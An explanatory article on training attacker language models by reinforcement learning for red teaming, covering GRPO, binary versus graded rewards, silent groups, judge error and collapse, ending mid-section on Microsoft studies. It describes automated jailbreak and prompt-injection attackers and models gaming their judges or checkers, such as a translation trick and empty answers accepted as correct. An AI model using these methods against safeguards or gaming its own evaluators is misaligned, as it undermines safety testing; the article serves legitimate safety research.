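# Sparse and binary rewards in reinforcement-learning red teaming: unstable gradients, weak credit assignment and collapse onto a few attack templates

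## How reinforcement learning trains an attacker model

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The systems here are large language models, programs that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and that developers train to refuse some requests. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, aimed to discover, measure and reduce models' harmful outputs, and released 38,961 attacks for others to study. But writing attacks by hand is expensive, which limits the number and variety of failures people find. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, therefore used a second language model to write them.

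The easy way to get attacks from an attacker model is to prompt it for them and keep the ones that work. A stronger way is to train the model by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score (the reward), and a training rule makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In red teaming, the reward is often only pass or fail, and the trained models often end up repeating a handful of attacks. It is hard to judge how much of this repetition comes from the pass-or-fail reward without knowing how the training works.

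### Attacker, target and judge

The model being trained, called the attacker, is used to test another model, called the target. A judge scores whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be almost anything that returns a score, such as a classifier trained on offensive text, a few lines of code that search the target's reply for a social security number, or another language model given a written criterion.

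In the simplest setup, each attempt is a single message. The attacker receives a request, which describes something the target should not do, and writes a message meant to make the target do it. The target replies, and the judge scores the reply. Training uses only this score, so it requires no access to the internals of the target or the judge. This is useful because a reply consists of discrete tokens, so there is usually no smooth function from the attacker's wording to the judge's score for an optimizer to follow directly, as Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*.

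Targets generate replies with some randomness, so the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an attack's reward as the judge's average score over the replies the target might give. However, it allows only one query to the target per attack, so it estimates that average from a single sampled reply.

An attack can also span several turns of conversation. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that sees the request and the whole conversation so far. At each turn it writes some private reasoning and then a message, and the target sees only the messages. The conversation ends when the judge finds a success or after five turns. The reward is 1 if the judge's harmfulness score passed 0.5 at any turn and 0 otherwise,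 so up to five messages share one reward.

### One training round

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical loop that a team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia built to test the guardrails on financial-services applications.

1. A generator produces four requests, and the attacker writes twelve candidate attacks for each, 48 in all.
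2. The system sends every attack to the target application and collects the replies.
3. The judge scores each reply for compliance with the policy, from 0 to 1. The reward is one minus that score, and a compliance score under 0.25 counts as a real break. (Many other systems use a plain 1 or 0 at this step.)
4. The training code throws out near-duplicates and failed measurements, then compares each attack's reward with the rewards of the other attacks on the same request. The result is the attack's advantage: how much better or worse than its siblings it did.
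5. One update to the attacker's weights makes attacks with a positive advantage more probable and attacks with a negative advantage less so. The updated attacker starts the next round.

The bank's runs lasted 50 rounds, so the attacker learned from at most 2,400 attacks. The team started with a version of an open model already modified not to refuse, since a model that refuses to write attacks earns no reward. Guo and colleagues dealt with the same problem by first fine-tuning their attacker on 397 example conversations, which also taught it the required output format.

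### From rewards to an update

Write $x$ for a request, $y$ for an attack and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that an attacker with weights $\theta$ produces that attack. This probability distribution is the attacker's policy. Training looks for weights that maximize the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The average is over requests drawn from a set $\mathcal{D}$ and attacks sampled from the attacker. With a pass/fail reward, $J$ is the probability that a sampled attack succeeds.

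To increase $J$, the training code needs to know which way to move the weights. Ronald J. Williams published the classic answer, REINFORCE, in 1992:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the attack $y$ more probable. The factor in front of it sets how far to move the weights, and whether to move along that direction or against it. The baseline $b$ is roughly the expected reward, so an attack becomes more probable if its reward is above $b$ and less probable if it is below. As long as the baseline does not depend on the attack, it leaves the average direction unchanged, and a good choice of baseline makes the estimate from a finite sample less noisy. Methods built on this rule are called policy-gradient methods.

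Where does the baseline come from? Older methods train a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many recent systems use in full or in part. GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same request and takes the group itself as the yardstick:

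$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean measures each attempt's reward relative to the other attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation puts the rewards for easy and hard requests on a common scale.

Suppose three attacks out of twelve succeed under a pass/fail reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one of the twelve succeeded, its advantage would be about +3.32 and each failure's about −0.30, so a rare success has a large effect on the weights. Because each attempt is scored relative to the others in its group, practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with earlier methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

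Two more parts keep the update from going too far. The attacks in a batch come from the attacker as it was before the update, and if the code takes several steps on the same batch, the current attacker is no longer the one that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, by weighting each advantage with a ratio: the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Call this ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of attack $i$. That token then contributes

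$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\hat A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ \hat A_i\,\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big)$$

where the clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. GRPO averages the contributions over the tokens of each attack to get $\bar\ell_i$, then averages over the group and subtracts a penalty. The whole objective is the expected value of

$$\frac{\bar\ell_1+\bar\ell_2+\dots+\bar\ell_G}{G}-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

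Clipping limits how much one batch can change the attacker. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 percent in a successful attack or fallen by 20 percent in a failed one. The bank's system makes only one pass over each batch, so it can omit both the ratio and the clipping.

The final term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from this model and was 0.02 in the bank's runs. Raising $\beta$ keeps the attacker's language natural and close to its original variety but reduces the reward somewhat, because training can move the attacker far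 from the reference model in search of higher reward only when $\beta$ is low.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). ASR@1 is the share of test requests on which a single attempt succeeds, and ASR@k is the share on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

The choice of $k$ strongly affects the reported success rate. If every attempt at every request had an independent 10 percent chance of success, ASR@1 would be 10 percent and ASR@10 about 65 percent, with the same attacker and target. The definition of an attempt also matters. Guo and colleagues report ASR@1 on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, but count a conversation of up to five turns as one attempt. By this measure, their attacker averaged 81.5 percent across twelve targets, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, after training against no model larger than a one-billion-parameter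 Llama.

### From 2022 to current use

Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind and New York University, built the full loop in 2022. Their attacker and target were both based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the judge was a smaller classifier of offensive language. The attacker wrote opening questions meant to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Before it was trained for this task, 3.7 percent of its half a million questions drew such replies. They then trained the attacker with an older policy-gradient method, adding a KL penalty to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-reward question.

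At the weakest penalty they tried, the success rate went above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions contained the same word. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries. The reward was graded, computed from the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive, so the attacker became repetitive even without a pass/fail reward. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI later used the same basic method against GPT-4 Turbo, again with a graded reward, and got a 96 percent success rate with almost no variety in the attacks.

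Academic groups have since modified the loop. Guo and colleagues applied it to conversations. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one model alternate between attacker and target, so that attack and defence improve together.

OpenAI uses trained attackers on its own products, mainly to test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in the Atlas browser. The attacker can try a draft attack in a simulator, which returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before committing to it. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that the attacker found and shipped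 it to all Atlas users. One reason OpenAI gave for choosing reinforcement learning was that success signals in such long tasks are sparse and delayed, since most attempts receive no reward and any reward comes only at the end.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger successor. It trained GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, as an attacker, using about as much computing power as the company spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. The attacker trains at the same time as a varied population of targets. It learns to cause failures, while the targets learn to resist them and still finish their tasks. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6.

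OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios in a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13 percent for human red teamers. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Under the definitions above, the first result is a rate per scenario and the second is a rate per attack. The attacks in the second result also came from the same attacker whose output was used to train GPT-5.6 Sol.

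Even at this scale, the reward for a prompt injection is close to the simplest possible. While drafting an attack, the attacker may query the target many times and read the target's replies and judges' comments. These intermediate calls don't affect the reward, which depends on whether the final attack followed the rules and achieved its goal. For attempts to get past a model's refusals, Wallace and colleagues instead use a graded rubric that measures how close the target's answer came to the most harmful one possible.

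## Binary, sparse and delayed rewards

GPT-Red's reward for prompt injection is binary, sparse against a robust target, and delayed until the attacker submits its final attack. Researchers often use "sparse" for all three properties, but they are separate. A reward is binary if it takes two values and graded if it takes many. It is sparse if nearly every attempt scores zero. It is delayed if it comes only at the end of a series of actions, so that all of them share it.

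Distinguishing binary, sparse and delayed rewards is useful because a fix for one may not help with the others. For example, partial credit for the final reply doesn't show which turn of a conversation mattered, and scoring every turn doesn't help much if all the scores are zero.

The designer of a reward chooses its values and timing, but how sparse it is also depends on the attacker, the target and the judge. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker at NVIDIA with a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output too malformed to contain an attack. This reward was close to binary but not sparse, because even before training the attacker succeeded on about 34 percent of test attempts at the kinds of goal used in training. The best trained version reached 85 percent.

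The same reward would be very sparse against a target that fails on 0.05 percent of attacks, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker that wrote 48 attacks a round, as the Commonwealth Bank's does, would succeed about once every 42 rounds, and the bank's runs last 50 rounds. Sparseness can also change during a run. In a self-play experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the target learned to resist its current approach.

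A graded reward can still be delayed. In the multi-turn version of GPT-Red's jailbreak task, the attacker steers a conversation for several turns before it makes the harmful request. The target's output gets a graded score from the harm rubric, but the opening turns get no score of their own.

Graded rewards can also be uninformative in applications where a filter can block a message before the target model replies. If a blocked message and an ordinary refusal both get the worst score, an attacker that learns to get past the filter but is still refused gets no higher score, however fine the scale. For such applications, Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank allow an intermediate score for attacks that pass the filter and get a reply.

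### The information in one verdict

If an attacker succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in one pass/fail verdict is the binary entropy:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A binary verdict gives an average of 1 bit of information when the attack success rate is 50 percent. This falls to 0.47 bits at 10 percent, about 0.08 at 1 percent and about 0.01 at 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, an attacker therefore needs around twelve verdicts to get as much information as one gives at 50 percent.

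Most of that information comes from the successes. At a 1 percent success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure 0.014, because the failure was almost certain anyway. The formula is symmetric, so an attacker that succeeds 99 percent of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per verdict on average. Pass/fail feedback is most informative at intermediate success rates, when the target is neither nearly impossible nor trivial to break.

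Even a full bit is not much. It settles whether the attack worked, but not which of its words made it work.

A graded score can carry more information than a pass/fail reward. Ten equally common scores would give 3.3 bits per attempt. But if 99 percent of replies are flat refusals with the lowest score, and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine scores, the average drops to about 0.11 bits, barely more than pass/fail gives. Grading helps when failures differ from one another and the judge can distinguish them.

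### Judge error when successes are rare

All of this assumes the judge is right. Suppose 0.5 percent of attacks truly succeed, and the judge catches every one of them but also wrongly accepts 1 percent of failures. Out of 10,000 attacks, 50 are real successes. The judge also accepts about 100 of the 9,950 failures, so two thirds of the rewarded attacks are false successes. If 30 percent of attacks succeeded, the same judge would accept 3,000 real successes and 70 false ones, so only about 2 percent of the rewarded attacks would be false successes. A judge that works well for a weak target can therefore be nearly useless for counting successful attacks on a strong one.

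The false successes also make the feedback look more informative than it is. In the 0.5 percent example, each verdict carries about 0.11 bits, up from 0.045 with a perfect judge, but only about 0.03 bits concern whether the attack really worked.

Surprisingly, this need not ruin the training. If the judge's mistakes are random, they depend only on whether the attack truly worked. A working attack earns a reward with a probability equal to the judge's true-positive rate (TPR), and a failed attack with a probability equal to its false-positive rate (FPR). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a simplified model of GRPO to work out the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs:

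$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid \text{good}]-\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid \text{bad}]=\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training improves the model if the numerator is positive, drifts if it is zero, and makes the model worse if it is negative. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with artificial judge noise, and the results matched this prediction.

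In the example above, the numerator is 0.99 and the false successes raise $\sigma$ from about 0.07 to 0.12. The gap shrinks from 14.2 to 8.2, so the attacker still learns the right thing, though at just under 60 percent of the speed. False successes outnumber real ones, but they are spread across many kinds of failed attacks, and each kind is rewarded only 1 percent of the time.

This result describes averages, though, and a small run may never get near them. With 48 attacks a round, the example gives about one real success every four rounds and one false success every two. Real models can also be more fragile than the formula implies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies mostly on maths and code, cites a Llama model that collapsed when experimenters flipped 30 percent of its rewards. The formula predicts only slower learning in that case.

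### Exploiting the judge

Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one controlled experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training with this checker cut the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the trigger gave too little advantage over other answers.

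If the same logic holds for red teaming, an attacker gains much more from exploiting the judge when real successes are rare. When honest answers usually earn the reward, a trick that works only half the time earns less than answering honestly. But if honest attacks work 0.5 percent of the time, a kind of attack that the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of the time earns ten times as much reward on average. This inference comes from arithmetic experiments rather than measurements on attackers.

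An attacker also influences the judge less directly than a model solving maths problems does. The judge scores the target's reply rather than the attack, so the attacker can exploit the judge only by getting the target to write replies it overrates. For example, the attacker can put the disallowed content in the attack and ask the target to translate it. The reply would then contain harmful material but give the user nothing new. Wallace and colleagues reject these attacks, along with any that don't resemble a plausible user conversation, to stop GPT-Red from gaming its rubric.

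An automated judge can be wrong about most of the replies it flags as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies that one such judge had flagged. The replies came from four open models under five kinds of attack. People rated 5,205 of them harmless and 1,437 harmful, so the judge was right on about 22 percent of the replies it flagged. (The paper swaps the harmless and harmful percentages, but the rest of its data fit the counts.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies, partly because the selection contained only replies that the first judge had flagged. Accuracy over all replies, including obvious refusals, would be higher.

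Some attacks benefit from judge errors even though they involve no learning. Best-of-N sampling tries many random variations of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the result the judge scores highest. A judge that wrongly accepts one reply in a thousand would almost certainly make at least one such error in 10,000 replies. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

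The study also includes an attack that uses the judge's score to optimize text added to the request. Across the attacks tracked, more optimization did not consistently raise either the judges' scores or the harmfulness of the replies as rated by human readers. The study is therefore strong evidence that judge error inflates success rates, but weaker evidence that attackers learn to cause that error.

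Adding more judges may not help much. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

### The reward-integrity study

Liu and colleagues studied false rewards in the Commonwealth Bank's working reinforcement-learning loop. They looked at two places where credit can be assigned wrongly, the attack itself and the judge's assessment of the reply.

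In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker must include specific personal information, such as a phone number, in a text without a detector flagging it. An attacker can cheat by leaving the number out or changing a digit, because the detector then has nothing to find. The bank's reward is therefore zero unless the exact value is present. But a simple text match can reject legitimate attempts that disguise the value with unusual characters, which loses useful training signal.

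The team compared several ways of checking whether a text contained the value, using 800 queries on attacker-written texts and 1,200 adapted from a public dataset. Some texts contained a decoy, such as a different number of the same kind. On the attacker-written texts, an older language-model checker wrongly reported the value as present in 13.5 percent of the cases where it was absent. The rate was 3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 2.5 percent for Jev, a specialized decision model from TypeSafe.

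The judge sometimes credited the attacker for the wrong kind of failure. For example, a reply might reveal personal data when the attacker's goal was to break an unrelated policy. The team searched the breaks that Opus 4.8 had credited and found 274 whose explanations didn't seem to match the attacker's goal. One author reviewed all 274 and confirmed that the attacker had not achieved its goal in any of them. Jev rejected 223 of them.

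Training a small, cheap model on Opus's past judgements raised its agreement with Opus from 53 to 92 percent. The trained model makes judging faster, but it may also repeat Opus's mistakes.

The 274 cases show that a strong judge can reward breaks that never happened, but they don't show how common this is, because the team went looking for suspicious cases. Jev's rejections are also hard to interpret. On a wider set of recorded replies, it did not credit about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited, so it may simply be stricter. The team did not retrain the attacker with a better judge, so the effect on what the attacker learns is unknown. They point out that a judge's mistake is not by itself evidence that the attacker learned to exploit it.

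### Pass/fail against graded rewards

The best argument for a pass/fail reward is that it pays for the thing evaluators want to measure. Suppose one kind of attack always draws a half-hearted answer that a harm rubric scores at 0.4. Another kind draws a complete answer, scoring 1, on 30 percent of attempts and a refusal, scoring 0, on the rest. A graded reward favours the half-hearted answers, by 0.4 to 0.3. A pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 favours the attacks that sometimes work, by 0.3 to 0. Its average is exactly the success rate of a single attempt, ASR@1. (ASR@k is another matter, since it also depends on whether repeated attempts fail together.)

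People also argue that pass/fail rewards are harder to game. This argument has some merit, because a graded score rewards every small step towards whatever the judge overrates. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on graded scores for its individual reasoning steps. When the experimenters rephrased its answers, 43 percent of its gain in reward disappeared, which means that wording accounted for much of the gain.

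But the number of possible reward values matters less here than what the judge checks. The same survey describes a language-model judge that gave only pass/fail verdicts on maths problems. Five of ten training runs against it collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. Rule-based detectors can be gamed too. Padmakumar and colleagues first trained attackers on a single goal at a time, using rule-based pass/fail detectors, and saw more reward gaming than they did later with language-model judges and a separate rubric for each goal. One detector looked only for code in the reply, so an ordinary network-monitoring script counted as malware. They changed the number of goals and the type of judge together, so it's hard to say which change reduced the gaming.

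Pass/fail rewards hide partial progress. If a target moves from a flat refusal to a partial answer, the attacker is probably getting closer to success, but it receives no credit.

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, compared a "dense" reward with a "sparse" one. Their attacker is a small neural network that chooses among five ways to rewrite an attack template, such as expanding or shortening it, and a separate language model does the rewriting. The dense reward measures how similar the target's reply is in meaning to a reference answer from a model without safety training. The sparse reward credits a reply only when that similarity passes 0.7 and, in its full definition, the reply contains no refusal phrases. Both rewards are given at every step, so the experiment tests the effect of partial credit but not of delay.

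The table gives success rates over five runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the trained attackers. The untrained column is for the original harmful requests, without rewriting.

| Target | Untrained | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
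| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The sparse reward clearly outperformed the dense reward on Qwen and Tiny-aya. The dense reward did slightly better on the two Llama models, but the intervals overlap. These results make the paper's main claim, that dense rewards are a primary driver of success, look too strong.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards do worse against targets that refuse more often, since the attacker then receives mostly zeros. The untrained column doesn't fit this very well, because Qwen resisted the original requests better than the larger Llama model, yet the sparse reward was still the best reward against Qwen. Perhaps the sparse reward's performance depends on how often the rewritten attacks succeed.

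In a second experiment, the team added safety filters before and after each target, which made successes rarer. The dense reward outperformed the sparse one in every combination. The team limited these runs to 10,000 steps because of their cost, so a slower start with the sparse reward may explain some of the difference.

The comparison also favors the sparse reward, because the measure of success uses the same similarity threshold and refusal check as that reward. However, the sparse reward also led to higher average similarity against Qwen, and that metric is closer to what the dense reward measures. Shifting the dense reward's range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] made the attacker worse, so not every difference comes from partial credit. The attacker also picks from only five rewriting operations, so it has far less to explore than a language model writing its own attacks.

 

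An attacker can train on one score while evaluators count successes with another. Liu and colleagues do this at the bank, where the attacker trains on the full compliance score but only scores under the threshold count as breaks. The attacker is therefore rewarded for partial progress without inflating the reported success rate. However, training on the graded score could still teach it to favor attacks that reliably get partial answers over those that occasionally get complete ones.

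## Why pass/fail feedback makes training unstable

GRPO trains the attacker by comparing rewards within a group of attempts at the same request. When successes are rare, most groups contain only failures, so every attempt gets the same pass/fail reward and the attacker doesn't change. In the few groups that contain a success, that one attack gets a very large weight, so a handful of samples can determine what the attacker learns.

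### Silent groups

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group adds nothing to the policy gradient. The same happens when every attempt succeeds. Only a group with at least one success and one failure provides a reward signal.

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$. All $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$, so

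$$P(\text{mixed})=1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

The table gives the share of silent groups for several success rates and group sizes.

| Success rate | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 5% | 81.5% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At a 1 percent success rate with sixteen attempts per request, about 85 percent of groups give the attacker no learning signal. At a 0.1 percent success rate, about 98 percent give none. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculated that most groups of eight give no signal when the success rate is below 8.3 percent. The same calculation gives a threshold of 4.2 percent for groups of sixteen, and in general the threshold is roughly 0.7 divided by the group size.

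These figures are optimistic because they assume all requests are equally hard. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that, for a fixed average success rate, varying difficulty can only increase the share of silent groups. For example, if every request has a 10 percent success rate, 18.5 percent of groups of sixteen are silent. If a fifth of the requests succeed half the time and the rest never do, the average is still 10 percent, but 80 percent of the groups are silent.

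### Large weights on rare successes

Now take a mixed group in which $k$ of the $G$ attempts succeed, and write $\hat p=k/G$. The mean reward is $\hat p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Putting these into the GRPO formula gives

$$\hat A_{\text{success}}=\frac{1-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

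With one success in sixteen, the success gets an advantage of about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26. With eight successes, every attempt gets +1 or −1. (Some code divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which changes the first pair to +3.75 and −0.25.)

Part of this imbalance comes from subtracting the mean. A lone success is 15/16 above the mean, while each failure is only 1/16 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies every advantage in the group by about 4.1, compared with 2 in an evenly split group, which roughly doubles the lone-success group's relative weight.

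He, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the squared advantages in a group sum to $G$ if the group is mixed and 0 if it is silent, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So a group's first success raises its influence from zero to full strength at once. In a group of sixteen, a lone success accounts for 15 of the total of 16.

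A lone success is often lucky. An attack with a 1 percent chance of working might succeed once, and the update then makes its whole text more probable, including words that had nothing to do with the success. If the judge wrongly marks a failed attack as a success, that attack gets the same +3.87.

### Which fault causes which kind of instability

Researchers call training "unstable" when learning stalls, when updates differ greatly from one batch to the next, or when the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, spikes. They also use the term when the attacker drifts away from its starting model without getting better at its task.

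Silent groups directly cause stalled learning, and they also make batches more variable because they leave so few groups to learn from. Suppose each round has 96 requests with sixteen attacks each, and every attack has a 0.1 percent chance of success. A round then has 1.5 mixed groups on average, and about one round in five has none. A mixed group almost always contains a single success, so the direction of the update depends heavily on which attack happened to work.

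Large weights on chance successes also cause drift, because they push the attacker towards features of particular attacks that may not help in general. They can contribute to spikes in the gradient norm too, but no advantage in a group of sixteen exceeds 3.87, so a gradient hundreds of times its usual size must have some further cause.

### Silent groups in maths and coding

The most detailed measurements of silent groups come from training models on maths or programming, where a program checks each answer and returns a pass/fail reward. Red teaming uses the same formulas, but its tasks and success rates differ.

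He et al. trained six models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems in groups of eight, and between 28 and 45 percent of the groups were silent. Across 245 training set-ups with different model sizes, problem difficulties and group sizes, the share of silent groups in the first 100 steps accounted for 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy. Silent groups may not have caused the poor results, though, because a small model working on hard problems would have many of them and would probably score badly anyway.

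Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school maths problems, sampling a group of four answers to each problem. In one run, 69 percent of 800 logged groups provided no training signal because all four answers received the same reward, and in most of these groups every answer was wrong. If the problems had been equally hard, the model's initial accuracy of about 25 percent would have produced only 32 percent of groups with identical rewards. After 200 training steps, accuracy had risen only from 25.5 to 28.4 percent. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7 percent.

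Group size may not explain all of this huge difference, because the runs with larger groups also had a shorter limit on answers and other changed settings. The gain also probably overstates how much maths the model learned. In a separate test on 200 questions, the untrained model got 81.4 percent right, compared with 25.5 percent in the main test. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to give answers in a form the main test accepted.

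The learning signal can also disappear during training. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter coding model on worked examples, for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each copy with GRPO in groups of eight attempts. The most heavily fine-tuned copy started with the highest success rate on a single attempt, 18.7 percent against 15.1 percent for the least fine-tuned copy, but it gained least from GRPO. At its best it solved 48 percent of problems within ten attempts, while the least fine-tuned copy reached 81 percent.

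They argue that heavy fine-tuning made the model's outputs too alike, so its groups became silent, meaning every attempt in a group got the same reward, and the model lost the signal it needed to recover. In one run, the heavily fine-tuned copy's single-attempt success rate fell from 8.5 percent at step 50 to 2 percent at step 200. At 2 percent, about 85 percent of groups of eight are silent even if all problems are equally hard. This explains well why the model stayed bad, but not why it got worse in the first place, because at a success rate of 18.7 percent the same formula gives only 19 percent silent groups.

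Adding a KL penalty did not fix the collapsed model. A larger model that started with success rates between 35 and 41 percent never collapsed. Attacker models often go through a similar fine-tuning stage, as Guo and colleagues' model did. If the result also applies to them, the version with the highest initial success rate is not always the best one to train further.

### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern when they trained small language models as agents that act over several turns. The agents played simple games or shopped in a simulated online store, and the training code scored each episode by its total reward. In some of the games, the agents' performance improved at first and then collapsed. Their reasoning was varied early on, but later they kept repeating the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap.

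The collapse had warning signs. With PPO, an older policy-gradient method that trains a second network to predict the baseline, the spread of rewards in one game dropped sharply at about step 40, while performance still looked good. The average reward collapsed around step 90, when the gradient norm also spiked. Across the games, agents seldom recovered after such a spike. With GRPO, training was steadier in that game, but collapse came sooner in two others. Neither method collapsed in the store, where rewards were high from the start.

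Wang and colleagues then trained only on the starting situations whose rewards varied most between attempts. Keeping the top 75 percent delayed the PPO agent's collapse in the same game from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. GRPO benefited less. This suggests that starting situations with little variation in reward can harm training as well as waste computing power.

A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), attributes the harm done by groups with no reward signal to the parts of the objective that don't depend on reward. These are the KL penalty and, in some systems, an entropy bonus, which favours less predictable output. The team sorted prompts into six bins by how much their rewards varied and measured what each part of the objective added to the gradient. The reward part grew with the variation, while the KL and entropy parts stayed about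 the same size, so on prompts with very little variation, most of the update came from terms unrelated to the task.

These terms treat every input alike, so they can weaken the link between the input and the model's reasoning. The team calls the result template collapse, in which the model still writes varied reasoning for a given input, but that reasoning changes little from one input to another.

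Whether this happens to an attacker depends on the training code. If the code drops silent groups before the update, the KL penalty never acts on them. The agents' rewards also included a small penalty for badly formatted responses, so they weren't purely pass/fail. The Echo Trap shows what can go wrong in multi-turn training, but it isn't direct evidence about attackers.

### Optimizer records from trained attackers

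Chris Tava, a researcher at Microsoft, published more direct evidence in two studies in November 2026. The first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each round, the attacker wrote sixteen attacks for each of 96 requests, and the reward was a pass/fail verdict from a classifier. Tava also trained the target after every second attacker update, and did three runs of 24 attacker updates each.

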